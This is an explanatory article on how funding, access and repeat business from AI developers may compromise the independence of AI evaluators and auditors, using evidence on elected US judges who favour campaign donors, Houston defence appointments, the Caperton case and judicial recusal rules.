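# Financial independence of AI auditors, evaluators and incident investigators

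## What does it mean to depend on a firm one judges?

People who test AI models, audit AI companies or investigate AI accidents are financially independent if they do not need money, or anything worth money, from the companies they judge. Few of them meet this standard. Developers, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time), hold the models, logs and internal records that a serious outside examination requires. Outside examinations therefore tend to happen because a developer has invited them, or has commissioned and paid for them, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

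People in other professions have long depended on those they judge. Companies hire the accountants who audit them, and parties to a dispute often choose and pay their arbitrator. In many American states, judges run for election and raise campaign money, some of it from people whose interests will later come before the court. Elected judges are the best-measured of these cases, so they are useful for studying how money affects judgment.

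Developers have their own reasons for wanting outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, lists three: these assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence of method, and supplement in-house expertise. An assessor who favours the developer can still supply expertise but provides little of the other two benefits.

### Four kinds of judge

An evaluator tests a model to measure, for example, whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen, whether it deceives its users, and how easily its safeguards can be bypassed. The developer relies on the results when deciding whether to release the model, and governments and customers rely on them too.

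An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard and gives an opinion on whether the company meets it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits of developers and name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the people who need such opinions. An insurer, for instance, cannot price a policy on a system it has no way to inspect.

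An incident investigator establishes what happened and why after an AI system causes harm or nearly does, much as air-crash investigators do in aviation. Injured people and regulators rely on the findings, as do rival developers, whose systems may have the same fault.

An adjudicator, meaning a judge or an arbitrator, rules on disputes between parties. Unlike a test result or an audit opinion, the ruling binds the losing party. According to Kalkar and colleagues, bodies that could adjudicate disputes over AI assessments are only beginning to form.

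One organisation can do several of these jobs, and the labels overlap in practice. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds it more useful to ask whether an assessor generates facts or analyses evidence that somebody else generated. For example, an assessor generates facts when it runs a hacking test on a model, and analyses evidence when it reviews a developer's own risk report. He expects that third parties should produce only a small part of the facts that matter, with the company reporting the rest. If he is right, many assessors will depend on the company for evidence even when they take none of its money.

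### What there is to lose

Dependence comes through several channels, and a single evaluator can be exposed to all of them. The examples here are invented.

- **Fees:** a developer pays a testing firm $400,000 to examine a model before release.
- **Donations:** a developer's founder gives to the charity that tests the developer's models.
- **Equity:** an auditor who once worked for a developer still owns its shares.
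- **In-kind support:** a developer gives an evaluator free use of its models, worth more than the evaluator's computing budget.
- **Access that the developer can withdraw:** an evaluator sees a model two weeks before release and has no right to see the next one.
- **Repeat business:** an audit firm's contract runs for a year, and the firm would like another.
- **Future jobs:** a tester knows that the company whose model she is testing pays three times her salary.

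Brundage and colleagues endorse a rule that an auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but they say this is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. They want audit firms to avoid material dependence on any one client. Other professions often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that an AI audit firm could stay under such a cap, because there are so few frontier developers to serve.

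Equity and jobs pose a similar problem because the field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred full-time staff were dedicated to testing frontier models in early 2026, and note that many experts hold shares in developers. Barring every shareholder might leave too few people to do the work. As a compromise, they propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and requiring disclosure from everyone else.

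In-kind support can make an evaluator more dependent than cash does. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the computing, funding and model access behind evaluations. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the evaluator holds the money for the funded period and the giver cannot take it back at will. It counts free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. A grant-maker can still decline to renew, so the difference lies in when support can be withdrawn. An evaluator on a two-year grant has two years in which to publish unwelcome findings.

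Of the things an assessor gets from a developer, access to its models may be the hardest to replace, because only the developer can grant it. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. The strength of that pressure depends on what the assessor could do without the developer. Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. The same loss would threaten the existence of an organisation that only tests unreleased models.

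### Two ways for money and findings to line up

Suppose an evaluator called Larkfield has tested 40 models for their readiness to help with cyberattacks. Of the 20 models from developers that fund Larkfield, 16 passed, compared with 10 of the 20 from developers that don't. What explains the difference?

Perhaps Larkfield's founders sincerely believe that a test should count only the attacks an amateur could carry out. Developers who have built their safeguards mainly against amateurs like Larkfield's method, score well on it and fund the firm. Those who have worked on stopping experts think the method naive, score worse and don't fund it. Larkfield would have reached the same findings without the money. This is a selection effect, in which funders back people who already agree with them.

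Or perhaps Larkfield uses a test that about half of all models pass, whoever built them. But when a funder's model narrowly fails, someone remembers that the grant is up for renewal in March, and the team reruns the test or accepts the developer's explanation of the bad result. Sixteen of the funders' models then pass, when only 10 would have passed without this leniency. This is a biasing effect, in which the evaluator decides differently in order to keep the funder's support.

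The record shows 16 and 10 either way. Kang and Shepherd (2026), in *Free to Judge Revisited*, who study elected judges and from whose work the two terms come, call the statistical relationship "basically identical" under the two accounts. They add that both can operate at once, since a judge may already favour business and then favour it a little more with an election coming. (Larkfield's figures have a third possible explanation, that developers with safer models are happier to pay for tests. A careful study has to allow for that as well.)

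We could tell selection from bias if Larkfield announced that it would close in two years and accept no more money from anyone. If selection explains the record, the funders' pass rate would not change, because the founders would still believe in their method and the funders' models would still do well on it. If bias explains it, Larkfield would no longer have a reason to be lenient, and the rate should fall back to about 10 in 20. A fall to 13 in 20 would suggest that both effects contributed.

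Elected courts offer a close substitute for the impractical experiment of closing an evaluator to see what happens. Many states bar judges from running again past a certain age. A judge in her last term before that age raised money and won office like any other, but she has no next campaign to fund. Kang and Shepherd compared judges' votes before and during such terms and found that the link between campaign money and votes weakened but did not disappear.

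The method removes only the need for future support. Gratitude for past money would remain, and so would the hope of a job, which matters far more to a 30-year-old evaluator than to a 70-year-old judge. The drop therefore measures only one kind of bias, and some of the remaining agreement may also be biased.

Kang and Shepherd worry more about bias than about selection, because a judge whom donors only selected still decides as she honestly thinks the law requires. This is less reassuring for AI, where developers who choose which evaluators to fund and admit will tend to keep those whose methods they like. The whole field can then drift toward those methods even if no evaluator slants a result. Bias and selection also need different remedies. Guaranteed long-term funding weakens the motive for bias, but it doesn't prevent selection if developers still choose who receives it.

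### Independence in fact and in appearance

In the US, *Qualifications of accountants* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) requires the auditors of public companies to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". Auditors are independent in fact if the client's money does not alter their judgment, and in appearance if an informed outsider who looked at the relationship would conclude that it does not.

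The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has a fairly exact test for whether an auditor appears independent. *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022), by SEC staff, explains that an auditor fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor cannot judge impartially. The SEC looks for four warning signs: the auditor shares an interest with the client or has an interest that conflicts with the client's, audits its own work, acts as the client's manager or employee, or acts as the client's advocate.

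The appearance of independence matters even when an auditor is honest, partly because investors have to trust an opinion before they can use it. It also matters because nobody, including the auditor, can directly check whether the auditor's judgment is independent. In a 1950 speech in the SEC Historical Society's archive, the speaker described auditors as "hired and fired by management" and warned that influence is most dangerous when the accountant does not recognise it. Much later, two SEC commissioners wrote in a statement that people and organisations are "so often inept at perceiving their own conflicts of interest". An evaluator's sincere assurance that funding has never affected its work is therefore weak evidence, and doubting it does not mean accusing anyone of lying.

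An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. One that takes a large fee may still report exactly what it found, while one that takes no fee and holds no shares may soften a paragraph because it wants access to the next model. A list of forbidden payments would catch the first evaluator and miss the second. SEC staff similarly criticize accountants who treat the rules as a checklist, because accountants must meet the general test as well as obey the specific prohibitions.

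AI has no agreed counterpart to the reasonable investor test. Adan and colleagues instead define independence by what the evaluator can do. Evaluators are independent when they can use their own judgment on methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. They must also have the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep working. An evaluator that is free to publish anything could still be unable to produce findings if its account were cancelled.

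### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

"Independent" is too blunt a word for comparing a judge, an accountant and a model tester. Five narrower questions do better:

1. Who pays?
2. Who picks the judge?
3. Who can end the relationship?
4. Who sets the scope of the work and the access to evidence?
5. Who controls publication?

The answer need not be the same party for every question. A donor to a judge's campaign supplies money and can withhold it next time, but does not appoint the judge, cannot dismiss her, has no say over the evidence and cannot stop the court from publishing its opinion. AI developers have more control over those who assess them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. They can usually also end the relationship, because they take part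 voluntarily, as Brundage and colleagues note.

### Grades of principal independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) object that professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. They propose a scale of "principal independence", where the principal is whoever controls the auditor. An audit's place on the scale depends on who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party, with the answers checked against contracts and payment records.

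- **Grade 0:** the AI system or its operators review their own work.
- **Grade 1:** a second team does the review, inside the same organisation and reporting line.
- **Grade 2:** a separate organisation does it, and the auditee (the audited company) engages and pays that organisation.
- **Grade 3:** a third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access.

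Ghanem and Al-Bander place most third-party audits of algorithms at grade 2. They assign each grade a probability that an auditor who has found a fault will report it: 0 at grade 0, 0.6 at grade 1, 0.9 at grade 2 and 1.0 at grade 3. They chose these values for a model and did not measure them, so the difference between 0.9 and 1.0 is not evidence of how payment by the client affects an audit.

The same model suggests that financial independence alone does not make an audit reliable. The scale for financial independence is one of three. The other two rate whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit and how easily somebody could have altered the evidence. An audit's overall grade is its lowest score on the three. On the assumed numbers, an outside firm that uses the auditee's own family of models finds and reports 8.9% of faults of the kind it handles worst,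 compared with 51.6% for an in-house team with unrelated tools and better-protected records. The figures are only as good as the assumptions, but a financially independent auditor can still share the blind spots of the system it audits.

The scale is a coarse measure of financial dependence. Grade 2 covers both a firm that earns 3% of its revenue from the auditee and one that earns 90%. Grade 3 combines payment, appointment and access, which leaves no place for a common kind of AI evaluator, the non-profit that is funded by philanthropic grants and tests a model with the developer's permission. It doesn't fit grade 2, because the developer does not pay it, or grade 3, because it has no enforceable access.

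## Do elected judges favour the people who fund their campaigns?

Elected judges in the United States rule more often for the interests that paid for their campaigns. Researchers have found this pattern among state supreme court justices voting on business disputes and among Houston trial judges appointing defence lawyers. How much of it is bias is much less clear. For business cases in state supreme courts, the scholars Michael Kang and Joanna Shepherd have estimated that bias accounts for about 15% of the link between money and votes, and in a separate estimate, half to two-thirds.

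### How judges win office and who pays

State judges make up 94% of American judges, and almost all of them must face voters to win or keep their jobs (Shepherd and Kang 2023, *Free to Judge*). Some run in partisan elections, where the ballot shows each candidate's party, and some in nonpartisan elections, where it doesn't. Others face only retention elections, where they run unopposed and voters decide whether to keep them.

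Retention campaigns rarely raise much money, but contested races for state supreme courts do. In 2015–16, spending reached at least $1 million in 27 of these races, a record at the time. Much of the money comes from people with interests before the courts. Business groups are among the largest donors. Lawyers gave 29% of the money in high-court elections from 2000 to 2009 (figures cited in *Does Public Financing Affect Judicial Behavior?*, Hazelton, Montgomery and Nyhan, 2021), and many of them argue cases before the judges they fund.

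Shepherd and Kang report that almost half of judges agree that contributions have at least "a little influence" on their decisions. Paul Pfeifer, an Ohio Supreme Court justice, said of the donors in his 1992 race, "They mean to be buying a vote" (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Do Campaign Donations in Judicial Races Influence Court Decisions?*, 2013). But donors may be giving to judges who would have voted their way anyway.

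### Votes that line up with money

In *The Partisan Price of Justice*, Kang and Shepherd (2011) assembled every supreme court case from all fifty states over four years. Judges who had taken more money from business interests were more likely to decide for business. In *Free to Judge*, they estimate that each $10,000 from a business raises the odds of a pro-business vote by about 1%. For a justice who would otherwise split her votes evenly, a $10,000 contribution raises the chance of a pro-business vote from 50% to 50.25%, and ten such contributions raise it to about 52.5%.

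*Justice at Risk* (Shepherd, 2013) analysed 2,345 business cases from 2010 to 2012 and again found that campaign money from business was associated with pro-business votes. Business litigants won 59.4% of the votes of justices who faced partisan elections, 48.8% from those who faced nonpartisan elections and 46.3% from appointed justices. Partisan states electing more Republicans can't fully explain this gap, because justices in partisan systems favoured business more than appointed justices of the same party did (65.2% against 49.5% for Republicans, and 50.9% against 43.4% for Democrats). But those states may also have different laws and voters, and raw percentages can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of money.

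The American Constitution Society, a liberal legal group, sponsored Shepherd's report to find out whether campaign money was putting fair courts at risk. The funder's view about the answer is a reason to check the work, though the group did encourage outsiders to review the data.

*The Partisan Foundations of Judicial Campaign Finance* (Kang and Shepherd, 2013) extended the analysis from business donors to the broad liberal and conservative coalitions of interest groups. The more money judges received from either coalition, the more likely they were to vote in its ideological direction. Kang and Shepherd nevertheless concluded in the abstract that a story of individual donors trading money for decisions is "too simplistic". The Republican and Democratic parties connect donors with candidates, so a judge who disappoints one business may have to worry about a whole network of supporters.

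*Partisan Justice*, Shepherd and Kang's study for the American Constitution Society, found the same pattern with party money. It examined disputes over elections, where judges' loyalties are unusually easy to see because one party's gain is often the other's loss. Judges favoured their own party more as its contributions to them rose.

### Judges who cannot run again

All of these findings could come from selection alone. Kang and Shepherd test for bias by looking at judges close to compulsory retirement, who have no next campaign to fund. Thirty-two states bar people past a certain age, usually around 70, from seeking another term on the state supreme court. Americans call a justice serving her last permitted term a lame duck.

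In *Free to Judge Revisited*, Kang and Shepherd applied this test to individual justices as they entered their last term. They dropped the states that appoint justices or hold only retention elections, which left nine. No justice in Oregon retired because of age between 2000 and 2023, so the sample was 31 justices from the other eight states: Alabama, Louisiana, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Texas and Washington.

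Research assistants then coded each justice's votes in up to 40 business cases a year, over the last term and the one before it. Every case was between a business and either an individual or a government body. A vote counted as pro-business if it left the business better off in any way, for example by cutting the damages it had to pay. The assistants coded almost 6,900 cases, and the regressions used 5,783 observations. The justices voted for the business 51% of the time. The main measure of campaign money was the share of a justice's contributions in her most recent election that came from business groups, which averaged 30.7% and ranged from zero to 85%.

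Kang and Shepherd used a logit model, a standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes because it keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × M + c × (M × L) + controls

Here p is the probability that the justice votes for the business and M is the percentage of her campaign money that came from business. L is 1 in her last term and 0 in the term before. The link between money and votes is therefore b in the earlier term and b + c in the last. If no longer needing donors weakens the link, c should be negative.

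The analysis controls for the total money the justice raised, her party and sex, the length of her term, and whether her last election was uncontested. It also controls for which side appealed, whether the business faced an individual or a government, and whether the state's elections are partisan. Each state and each year has its own baseline, to allow for states whose law favours business and years in which courts everywhere leaned one way. The standard errors allow for correlation between votes by the same justice.

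| | Earlier term | Last term | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on business share, in log-odds | 0.0228 | 0.0194 | 15% |
| Rise in chance of a pro-business vote, for one more percentage point of business money | 0.53 points | 0.45 points | 15% |
| The same, for a rise from 30.7% to 40.7% business money | 5.39 points | 4.62 points | 14% |

Take two otherwise similar justices, one with 30.7% of her money from business and one with 40.7%. In 100 business cases, the second would cast about 5.4 more pro-business votes than the first in the earlier term and about 4.6 more in the last term. The fall is 0.77 votes per 100 cases. At 40 such cases a year over a six-year term, it comes to roughly two votes. (For both terms together, Kang and Shepherd report a rise of 0.58 points per point of business money. That figure must be a slip, because a logit coefficient of 0.0218, which they give for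 it, cannot produce more than about 0.55.)

The weakening began with the last term and did not grow as retirement approached. This favours the re-election explanation over ageing or fatigue, whose effects would be expected to build up gradually. The result also held when Kang and Shepherd removed the controls or used a different type of model for yes-or-no outcomes.

Still, the 15% figure is uncertain, because the gap between the two coefficients (0.0034) is smaller than the standard error of either one (0.0040 and 0.0036). Kang and Shepherd report that the gap is statistically significant on a Wald test, which checks whether two coefficients differ by more than chance would explain, but they don't give the test statistic. They could well be right, because both estimates come from the same 31 people. Their errors should therefore largely move together, which can make even a small gap significant.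 By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the two estimates would need a correlation of about 0.9 for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The model also has two gaps. It includes a baseline for each state and year but not for each justice, so it still partly compares justices with one another. The published results also list no separate effect for being in a last term. If all 31 justices drifted a few points away from business in their last term, regardless of who had funded them, the drift could appear in a model without that effect as a weaker link with money.

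A judge who leaves electoral politics no longer has to please voters or donors. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reviewed studies in which election campaigns made judges harsher toward criminal defendants, so judges evidently respond to voters as well. In a pro-business district, a justice may raise more money from business and also vote for business to please the electorate. Some of the drop in her votes for business in her last term would then occur because she no longer faces voters.

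Other considerations suggest that 15% is too low. Many of the coded cases mattered only to the litigants, as Kang and Shepherd point out. A judge's general sympathy for business might show even in a minor contract dispute, whereas fear of losing donors should matter mostly in the few cases that donors watch. Averaging over all cases would then hide some of the bias that this fear causes. Donors to a 68-year-old judge's final campaign also know that she won't need their money again, so they have more reason to pick someone who truly agrees with them. Judges in their last term would then be more sympathetic to their donors to begin with, which would mask part of the fall in bias.

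### Different judges or the same judges

*Free to Judge* gives a far larger estimate. Kang and Shepherd used three years of cases from all fifty states to compare lame ducks with other elected justices who could still run. The link between money and votes was half to two-thirds weaker among the lame ducks. Kang and Shepherd describe the newer study as confirming the book, but it confirms the direction of the effect and not its size.

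If the whole drop is due to bias and everything that remains is due to selection, the book implies that bias accounts for at least half of the link, while the newer study implies that selection accounts for about 85% of it. Justices who never needed to raise money again would therefore vote quite differently by the book's figures, but much as they do now by the newer study's, because donors would still have helped to choose who sits on the court.

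Both studies look at justices in their last term before compulsory retirement, so their answers most likely differ so much because they compare those justices with different groups. The book compares them with all the other elected justices, while the newer study compares them with themselves earlier in their careers. Both results can be correct if money and votes were more tightly linked among the other justices than they had ever been among the retiring justices before their last term.

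Lame-duck justices' votes may match their donors' interests less closely because donors chose the other justices more carefully. A justice near 70 may have first won her seat when campaigns were cheaper and donors looked less closely at candidates' views, while a colleague of 50 won an expensive race in which business groups vetted every candidate. Her votes would then match her donors' interests less closely than his, even if neither had ever changed a decision to please a donor. The book's comparison would count this difference in selection as bias. Kang and Shepherd controlled for a range of factors and checked that the greater age of lame ducks did not explain the result, but controls are unlikely to capture how well donors knew each candidate. They adopted the newer design partly to avoid this problem.

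Or the other justices may have been under more pressure. The 31 justices in the newer study all kept their seats until the law required them to leave. Many were probably secure well before their last term, and secure incumbents have less reason to fear their donors. If so, they had little bias to lose, and 15% is a fair estimate for them but too low for a first-term justice facing a well-funded opponent.

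Following the same judges over time is the better way to test whether they change when they stop needing money, and it finds the smaller effect. That result deserves more weight on this question, though a sample of 31 long-serving justices can't establish what happens to judges in general. *Partisan Justice*, however, finds that in election disputes the influence of campaign money "largely disappears" among lame ducks. The share of bias may vary with how much a judge needs a donor and how directly the case affects that donor.

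### Paying for cases in Houston

Trial judges in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, appoint private lawyers to defend people who cannot afford one, and the state pays the lawyers. These appointments are a benefit that is much easier to trace than a vote. A rotating list, known as the wheel, is supposed to assign the lawyers at random, but judges have been able to influence who gets the work. It pays about $600 a case on average and can be lucrative, especially for a lawyer who spends only a day or two on each case.

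In *Pay to Play?*, Sukhatme and Jenkins (2021) matched 290,633 felony cases from 2005 to 2018 with records of lawyers' campaign donations. Among pairs of lawyers and judges who had worked together at least once, lawyers who had donated to the judge received an average of 53 cases from that judge, while those who had not donated averaged 24. The donations were small, averaging $338.

Sukhatme and Jenkins found that the same lawyers received more cases from judges they had funded than from judges they had not. They made this comparison because donors may have been better lawyers. Donors were slightly more experienced than other lawyers and had attended slightly better-ranked law schools. In 55% of the lawyer-judge pairs with a donation, the lawyer first gave in the year they became eligible for appointments or within the next three years, which Sukhatme and Jenkins interpret as an "entry fee".

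Friendship could still explain much of this. A lawyer may donate to a judge she gets on with, who may have been sending her cases for years because he thinks well of her. *Judges for Sale* (Yáñez and Sukhatme, 2023) addresses that possibility by using more than 800,000 case assignments in Harris County from 2000 to 2020 to examine what happened in the month when a lawyer donated.

To see how the comparison works, suppose a lawyer called Ruiz normally gets one case a month from Judge Abbott and one from Judge Boyd. In March she donates to Abbott's campaign. If Ruiz is an excellent lawyer, or has made time for more work, both judges should send her more cases in March. If Abbott favours her because they are old friends, he should favour her in February and April too. An increase from Abbott alone, and only in March, fits neither explanation and suggests that the donation influenced him.

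Yáñez and Sukhatme found that donors received twice as many cases as non-donors in the month of their contribution. They attribute nearly two-thirds of the extra cases to the contribution itself and the rest to the lawyer and judge already getting along for professional, ideological or personal reasons. In a 2026 talk at the University of Houston Law Center, Sukhatme responded to the objection that donors might get more cases because they are better lawyers. He said better lawyers should get more cases from every judge, but "they're only getting them from the judge to ...".

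He also estimated that lawyers got back roughly $6 for every $1 they gave, compared with about $28 in the earlier study. The two figures cover different years and come from different methods, but one would expect a lower estimate when the donation is no longer credited with all the work a lawyer gets from a friendly judge.

The donors' clients did worse in cases that ended in the month of a donation. Judges dismissed fewer of these cases, and more of the clients were convicted and jailed. Yáñez and Sukhatme see signs that judges closed donors' cases quickly so that the lawyers could collect their fees and take on new cases. According to Sukhatme, clients who paid the same lawyers privately did not do worse, which counts against the idea that the lawyers were just distracted that month. *Pay to Play?* had found much smaller differences over the whole period. Donors obtained a dismissal, reduced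 charge or acquittal for 37.0% of charges, compared with 37.5% for other lawyers, and Sukhatme and Jenkins warned that unseen differences between cases could be responsible.

Comparing months leaves some room for doubt. Ruiz might have visited Abbott in March to ask for work and handed over a cheque while she was there, in which case the request may have mattered more than the money. Or Abbott might have sent the cases first and Ruiz might have donated out of gratitude. Oh (2025), in *Does discretion by elected judges benefit defendants, or judges?*, points out that the method also assumes a particular timing for favours. If a gift in March brought Ruiz a few extra cases in every month of the year, the comparison would wrongly attribute them to friendship and underestimate the effect of money.

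Oh studied the lawyers' side of the exchange. In Travis County, home to Austin, judges bypassed the wheel in nearly 45% of appointments until a 2015 reform took away that choice. If lawyers had been donating to get work, those who had benefited most from the judges' discretion should have cut their donations most after the reform. Donations made out of friendship or shared politics should have changed little.

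Donations fell most among the lawyers who had benefited most from the judges' discretion. Among the third of lawyers with the highest rates of hand-picked appointments, the likelihood of donating to a given judge fell by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points among those who had received none. Oh estimates that ending the judges' discretion reduced the average lawyer's likelihood of donating by 21%. Convictions also fell by 9–13%, which suggests that the judges had not been using their discretion to find better lawyers for poor defendants. The donation results cover only seven judges and 140 lawyers, but the study avoids the problem of timing. Together with the Houston results, it makes an innocent explanation hard to defend.

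The evidence of bias is stronger for trial judges choosing lawyers than for state supreme courts deciding cases, perhaps partly because a trial judge may never have to explain picking one qualified lawyer over another. Supreme court justices vote in public, alongside colleagues who may disagree, and the court has to give legal reasons for its decision.

### Weak, mixed and disputed findings

Other evidence that campaign contributions influence judges is less consistent, and some of it relies on weak methods. Chris Bonneau and Damon Cann examined supreme court decisions in Michigan, Nevada and Texas, and the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reported that contributions appeared to influence decisions only in some cases.

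Part of the inconsistency may reflect real differences between judges. A multi-state study by Ryan Rebe, whose abstract Public Citizen reproduced, found that judges were more likely to side with lawyers who had given to them, but that the link depended on how competitive the judge's seat was, with landslide winners less likely to vote with their contributors. We would expect this if judges favour donors because they need them, and it fits the reading of the lame-duck studies in which secure justices had little bias to begin with. However, landslide winners may differ from other judges in many ways, including the kind of donor they attract.

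Older studies mostly found that judges tended to vote in line with their donors' interests. As Hazelton and colleagues recount, Stephen Ware showed in 1999 that Alabama justices tended to rule for their donors' interests in arbitration cases, and Eric Waltenburg and Charles Lopeman found in 2000 that judges backed by plaintiffs' lawyers voted more often for plaintiffs in injury cases. Neither result shows whether donations influenced the judges' votes or donors supported judges who already favoured their side.

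Researchers who tried to go further had to make assumptions that critics could challenge. In *Justice for Sale?*, Cann (2007) studied the Georgia Supreme Court's 2003 term and concluded that lawyers' contributions directly affected its decisions. His statistical method required an instrument, which is a factor that affects how likely a lawyer is to have donated but has no other effect on the judge's vote. One of his instruments was whether a public defender argued the case.

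Hazelton and colleagues find this implausible. A defendant with an overworked public defender may lose because of a poor defence rather than campaign money. They raise a similar worry about a 2012 study by Cann and others, which compared judges of similar ideology who had and had not received money from a lawyer in the case. Matching on ideology helps only if the judges are also alike in everything else that might lead a lawyer to donate. Their own study avoids these assumptions by examining what happened when North Carolina offered its judges public campaign money. They found that justices who took it became relatively less favourable to lawyers who had donated.

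Careless use of correlations can also do harm. In 2008, Vernon Palmer and John Levendis used correlations to question how justices on Louisiana's supreme court voted. Other scholars sharply criticised the work, and the dean of Tulane Law School wrote the court a letter of apology.

Exact figures also call for caution for a more general reason. *Judge AI* (2026), which compares language models with human judges, notes that research on judges has made real progress in finding which outside influences matter but little in measuring how much. It attributes this partly to the reliance on reported decisions. Parties settle many disputes before any judge rules, and they take the likely ruling into account when they do. If everyone knows that a court favours business, an injured customer with a middling case will accept the company's offer, and only customers with strong cases will continue. The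 court may then rule for business about half the time and look balanced. Kang and Shepherd's justices voted for business 51% of the time, which is consistent with either a neutral court or a biased one whose reputation had led people with weaker claims to settle.

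## What reduces donor favouritism among judges?

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to stop judges favouring their campaign donors. The usual remedy is recusal, in which a judge with a conflict of interest steps aside from the case, but most states with elected courts let judges decide whether to recuse themselves. A few states have instead tried to change where campaign money comes from. The most direct evidence for that approach comes from two justices in North Carolina, which has since abolished its scheme.

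### *Caperton* and the probability of bias

A West Virginia jury awarded $50 million to Hugh Caperton, a businessman who had gone bankrupt after the A.T. Massey Coal Company cancelled a contract with him. Before the appeal reached the state's supreme court, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat there. He gave the legal maximum of $1,000 to Benjamin's campaign and about $2.5 million to a political group that supported Benjamin, and spent the rest independently. This was three times as much as Benjamin's own campaign committee spent. Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes, refused to step aside from the case, and joined the 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict.

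In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Benjamin had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair hearing. Due process had long required judges to step aside when they stood to gain money from a case. *Judicial Recusal in Wisconsin and Beyond* (Clinger and Yablon, 2023) recounts that the Court ruled in 1927 against a village mayor who tried criminal cases and earned extra pay only when he convicted. Benjamin had no such stake in Massey's appeal, but the majority held that a judge must also step aside when "the probability of actual bias" is too high for the Constitution to tolerate.

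This test is objective, so nobody has to prove what the judge was thinking. A court asks whether the support would tempt an average judge to be unfair. It compares the donor's spending with the rest of the campaign's money and with total spending in the election, and considers whether the spending seems to have affected the result. The court also considers timing. Blankenship spent his money when Massey's appeal was already foreseeable.

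Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought the test too vague to apply. He listed 40 questions that the majority had left open (reprinted in full by Mass Law Blog), starting with "How much money is too much money?" He also feared that litigants would accuse judges of bias more often and that the public would come to assume the worst of judges. Dorf on Law's *Recusal and Due Process* (2009) said many of the questions were excellent material for law exams but was less sure that they proved his point.

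Litigants around the country filed motions citing *Caperton*, but Clinger and Yablon found no case in the 14 years after the decision in which a court held that the Constitution required a judge to step aside because of campaign money. Judges have responded to the unclear standard by deciding in almost every case that the judge could stay.

### A threshold in dollars

A state can answer Roberts's first question by choosing a figure, as the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, has recommended since 1999. Under the ABA's *Rule 2.11(A)(4)*, a judge must step aside if she knows, or learns from a timely motion, that a party, its lawyer or the lawyer's firm has given her campaign more than a set amount within a set number of years. The ABA left both numbers for states to fill in. *Recusal as Remedy* (Edelstein and Benesh, 2024) reports that only a handful of states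 have adopted a version of the rule, and that Nevada and Wisconsin expressly rejected it.

A good donation threshold for recusal is hard to choose. A high threshold misses small donors, such as the lawyers who got extra appointments in Houston, while a low one would keep many judges off many cases. Hazelton and colleagues examined 125 divided decisions of North Carolina's supreme court between 1997 and 2009. In 43 of them, at least one justice had taken money from a lawyer in the case, often only a few hundred dollars. Nevada's supreme court wrote in 2000 that mandatory recusal over contributions would "severely and intolerably" obstruct the courts' work. A fixed threshold might also let lawyers remove a judge they dislike from a case by donating slightly more than the limit.

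### Do recusal rules deter donors?

A recusal rule could reduce favouritism even if no judge ever steps aside, because a lawyer who hopes for favours has no reason to make a donation that will disqualify the judge. Edelstein and Benesh looked for this effect in 219 state supreme court races in 22 states from 2010 to 2020. They grouped the states by how their codes of judicial conduct dealt with campaign contributions, and compared how much money the candidates in each group raised.

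| Contributions as a ground for recusal | Median raised per race | Coefficient | Money raised, compared with states that rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out (3 states) | $1,465,461 | baseline | |
| Not mentioned (12 states) | $465,449 | −1.380 | 75% lower |
| Named as a possible ground (8 states) | $347,660 | −1.138 | 68% lower |

(Georgia counts twice, because it changed its rule.)

The coefficients come from a regression on the natural logarithm of the money raised in each race, in 2020 dollars. It controls for many other influences, including how close the race was, whether an incumbent was running, whether the election was partisan and how strictly the state regulates campaign finance. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient of b multiplies the money by e^b. A coefficient of −1.380 therefore means 75% less money (e^−1.380 = 0.252), and −1.138 means 68% less (e^−1.138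 = 0.320). A race that would raise $1 million in a state that rules out recusal would raise about $252,000 if the code didn't mention contributions and about $320,000 if it named them.

Codes that don't mention contributions seem to deter donors at least as much as codes that name them as a ground for recusal. This is odd if donors stay away because they fear recusal, since they should then give least where the code names contributions. The difference between the two coefficients (0.242) is small beside their standard errors (0.428 and 0.482), so these results don't show that strict codes attract money, but they also give no sign that naming contributions deters donors further. Edelstein and Benesh found that most of the effect lay between states that rule out recusal and all the others, with 276% more money in the states that rule it out. They suggest that donors treat the rules as signals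 of how much influence they can have. A guarantee that a gift will never disqualify the judge may be a clearer signal than a rule that judges can interpret as they like.

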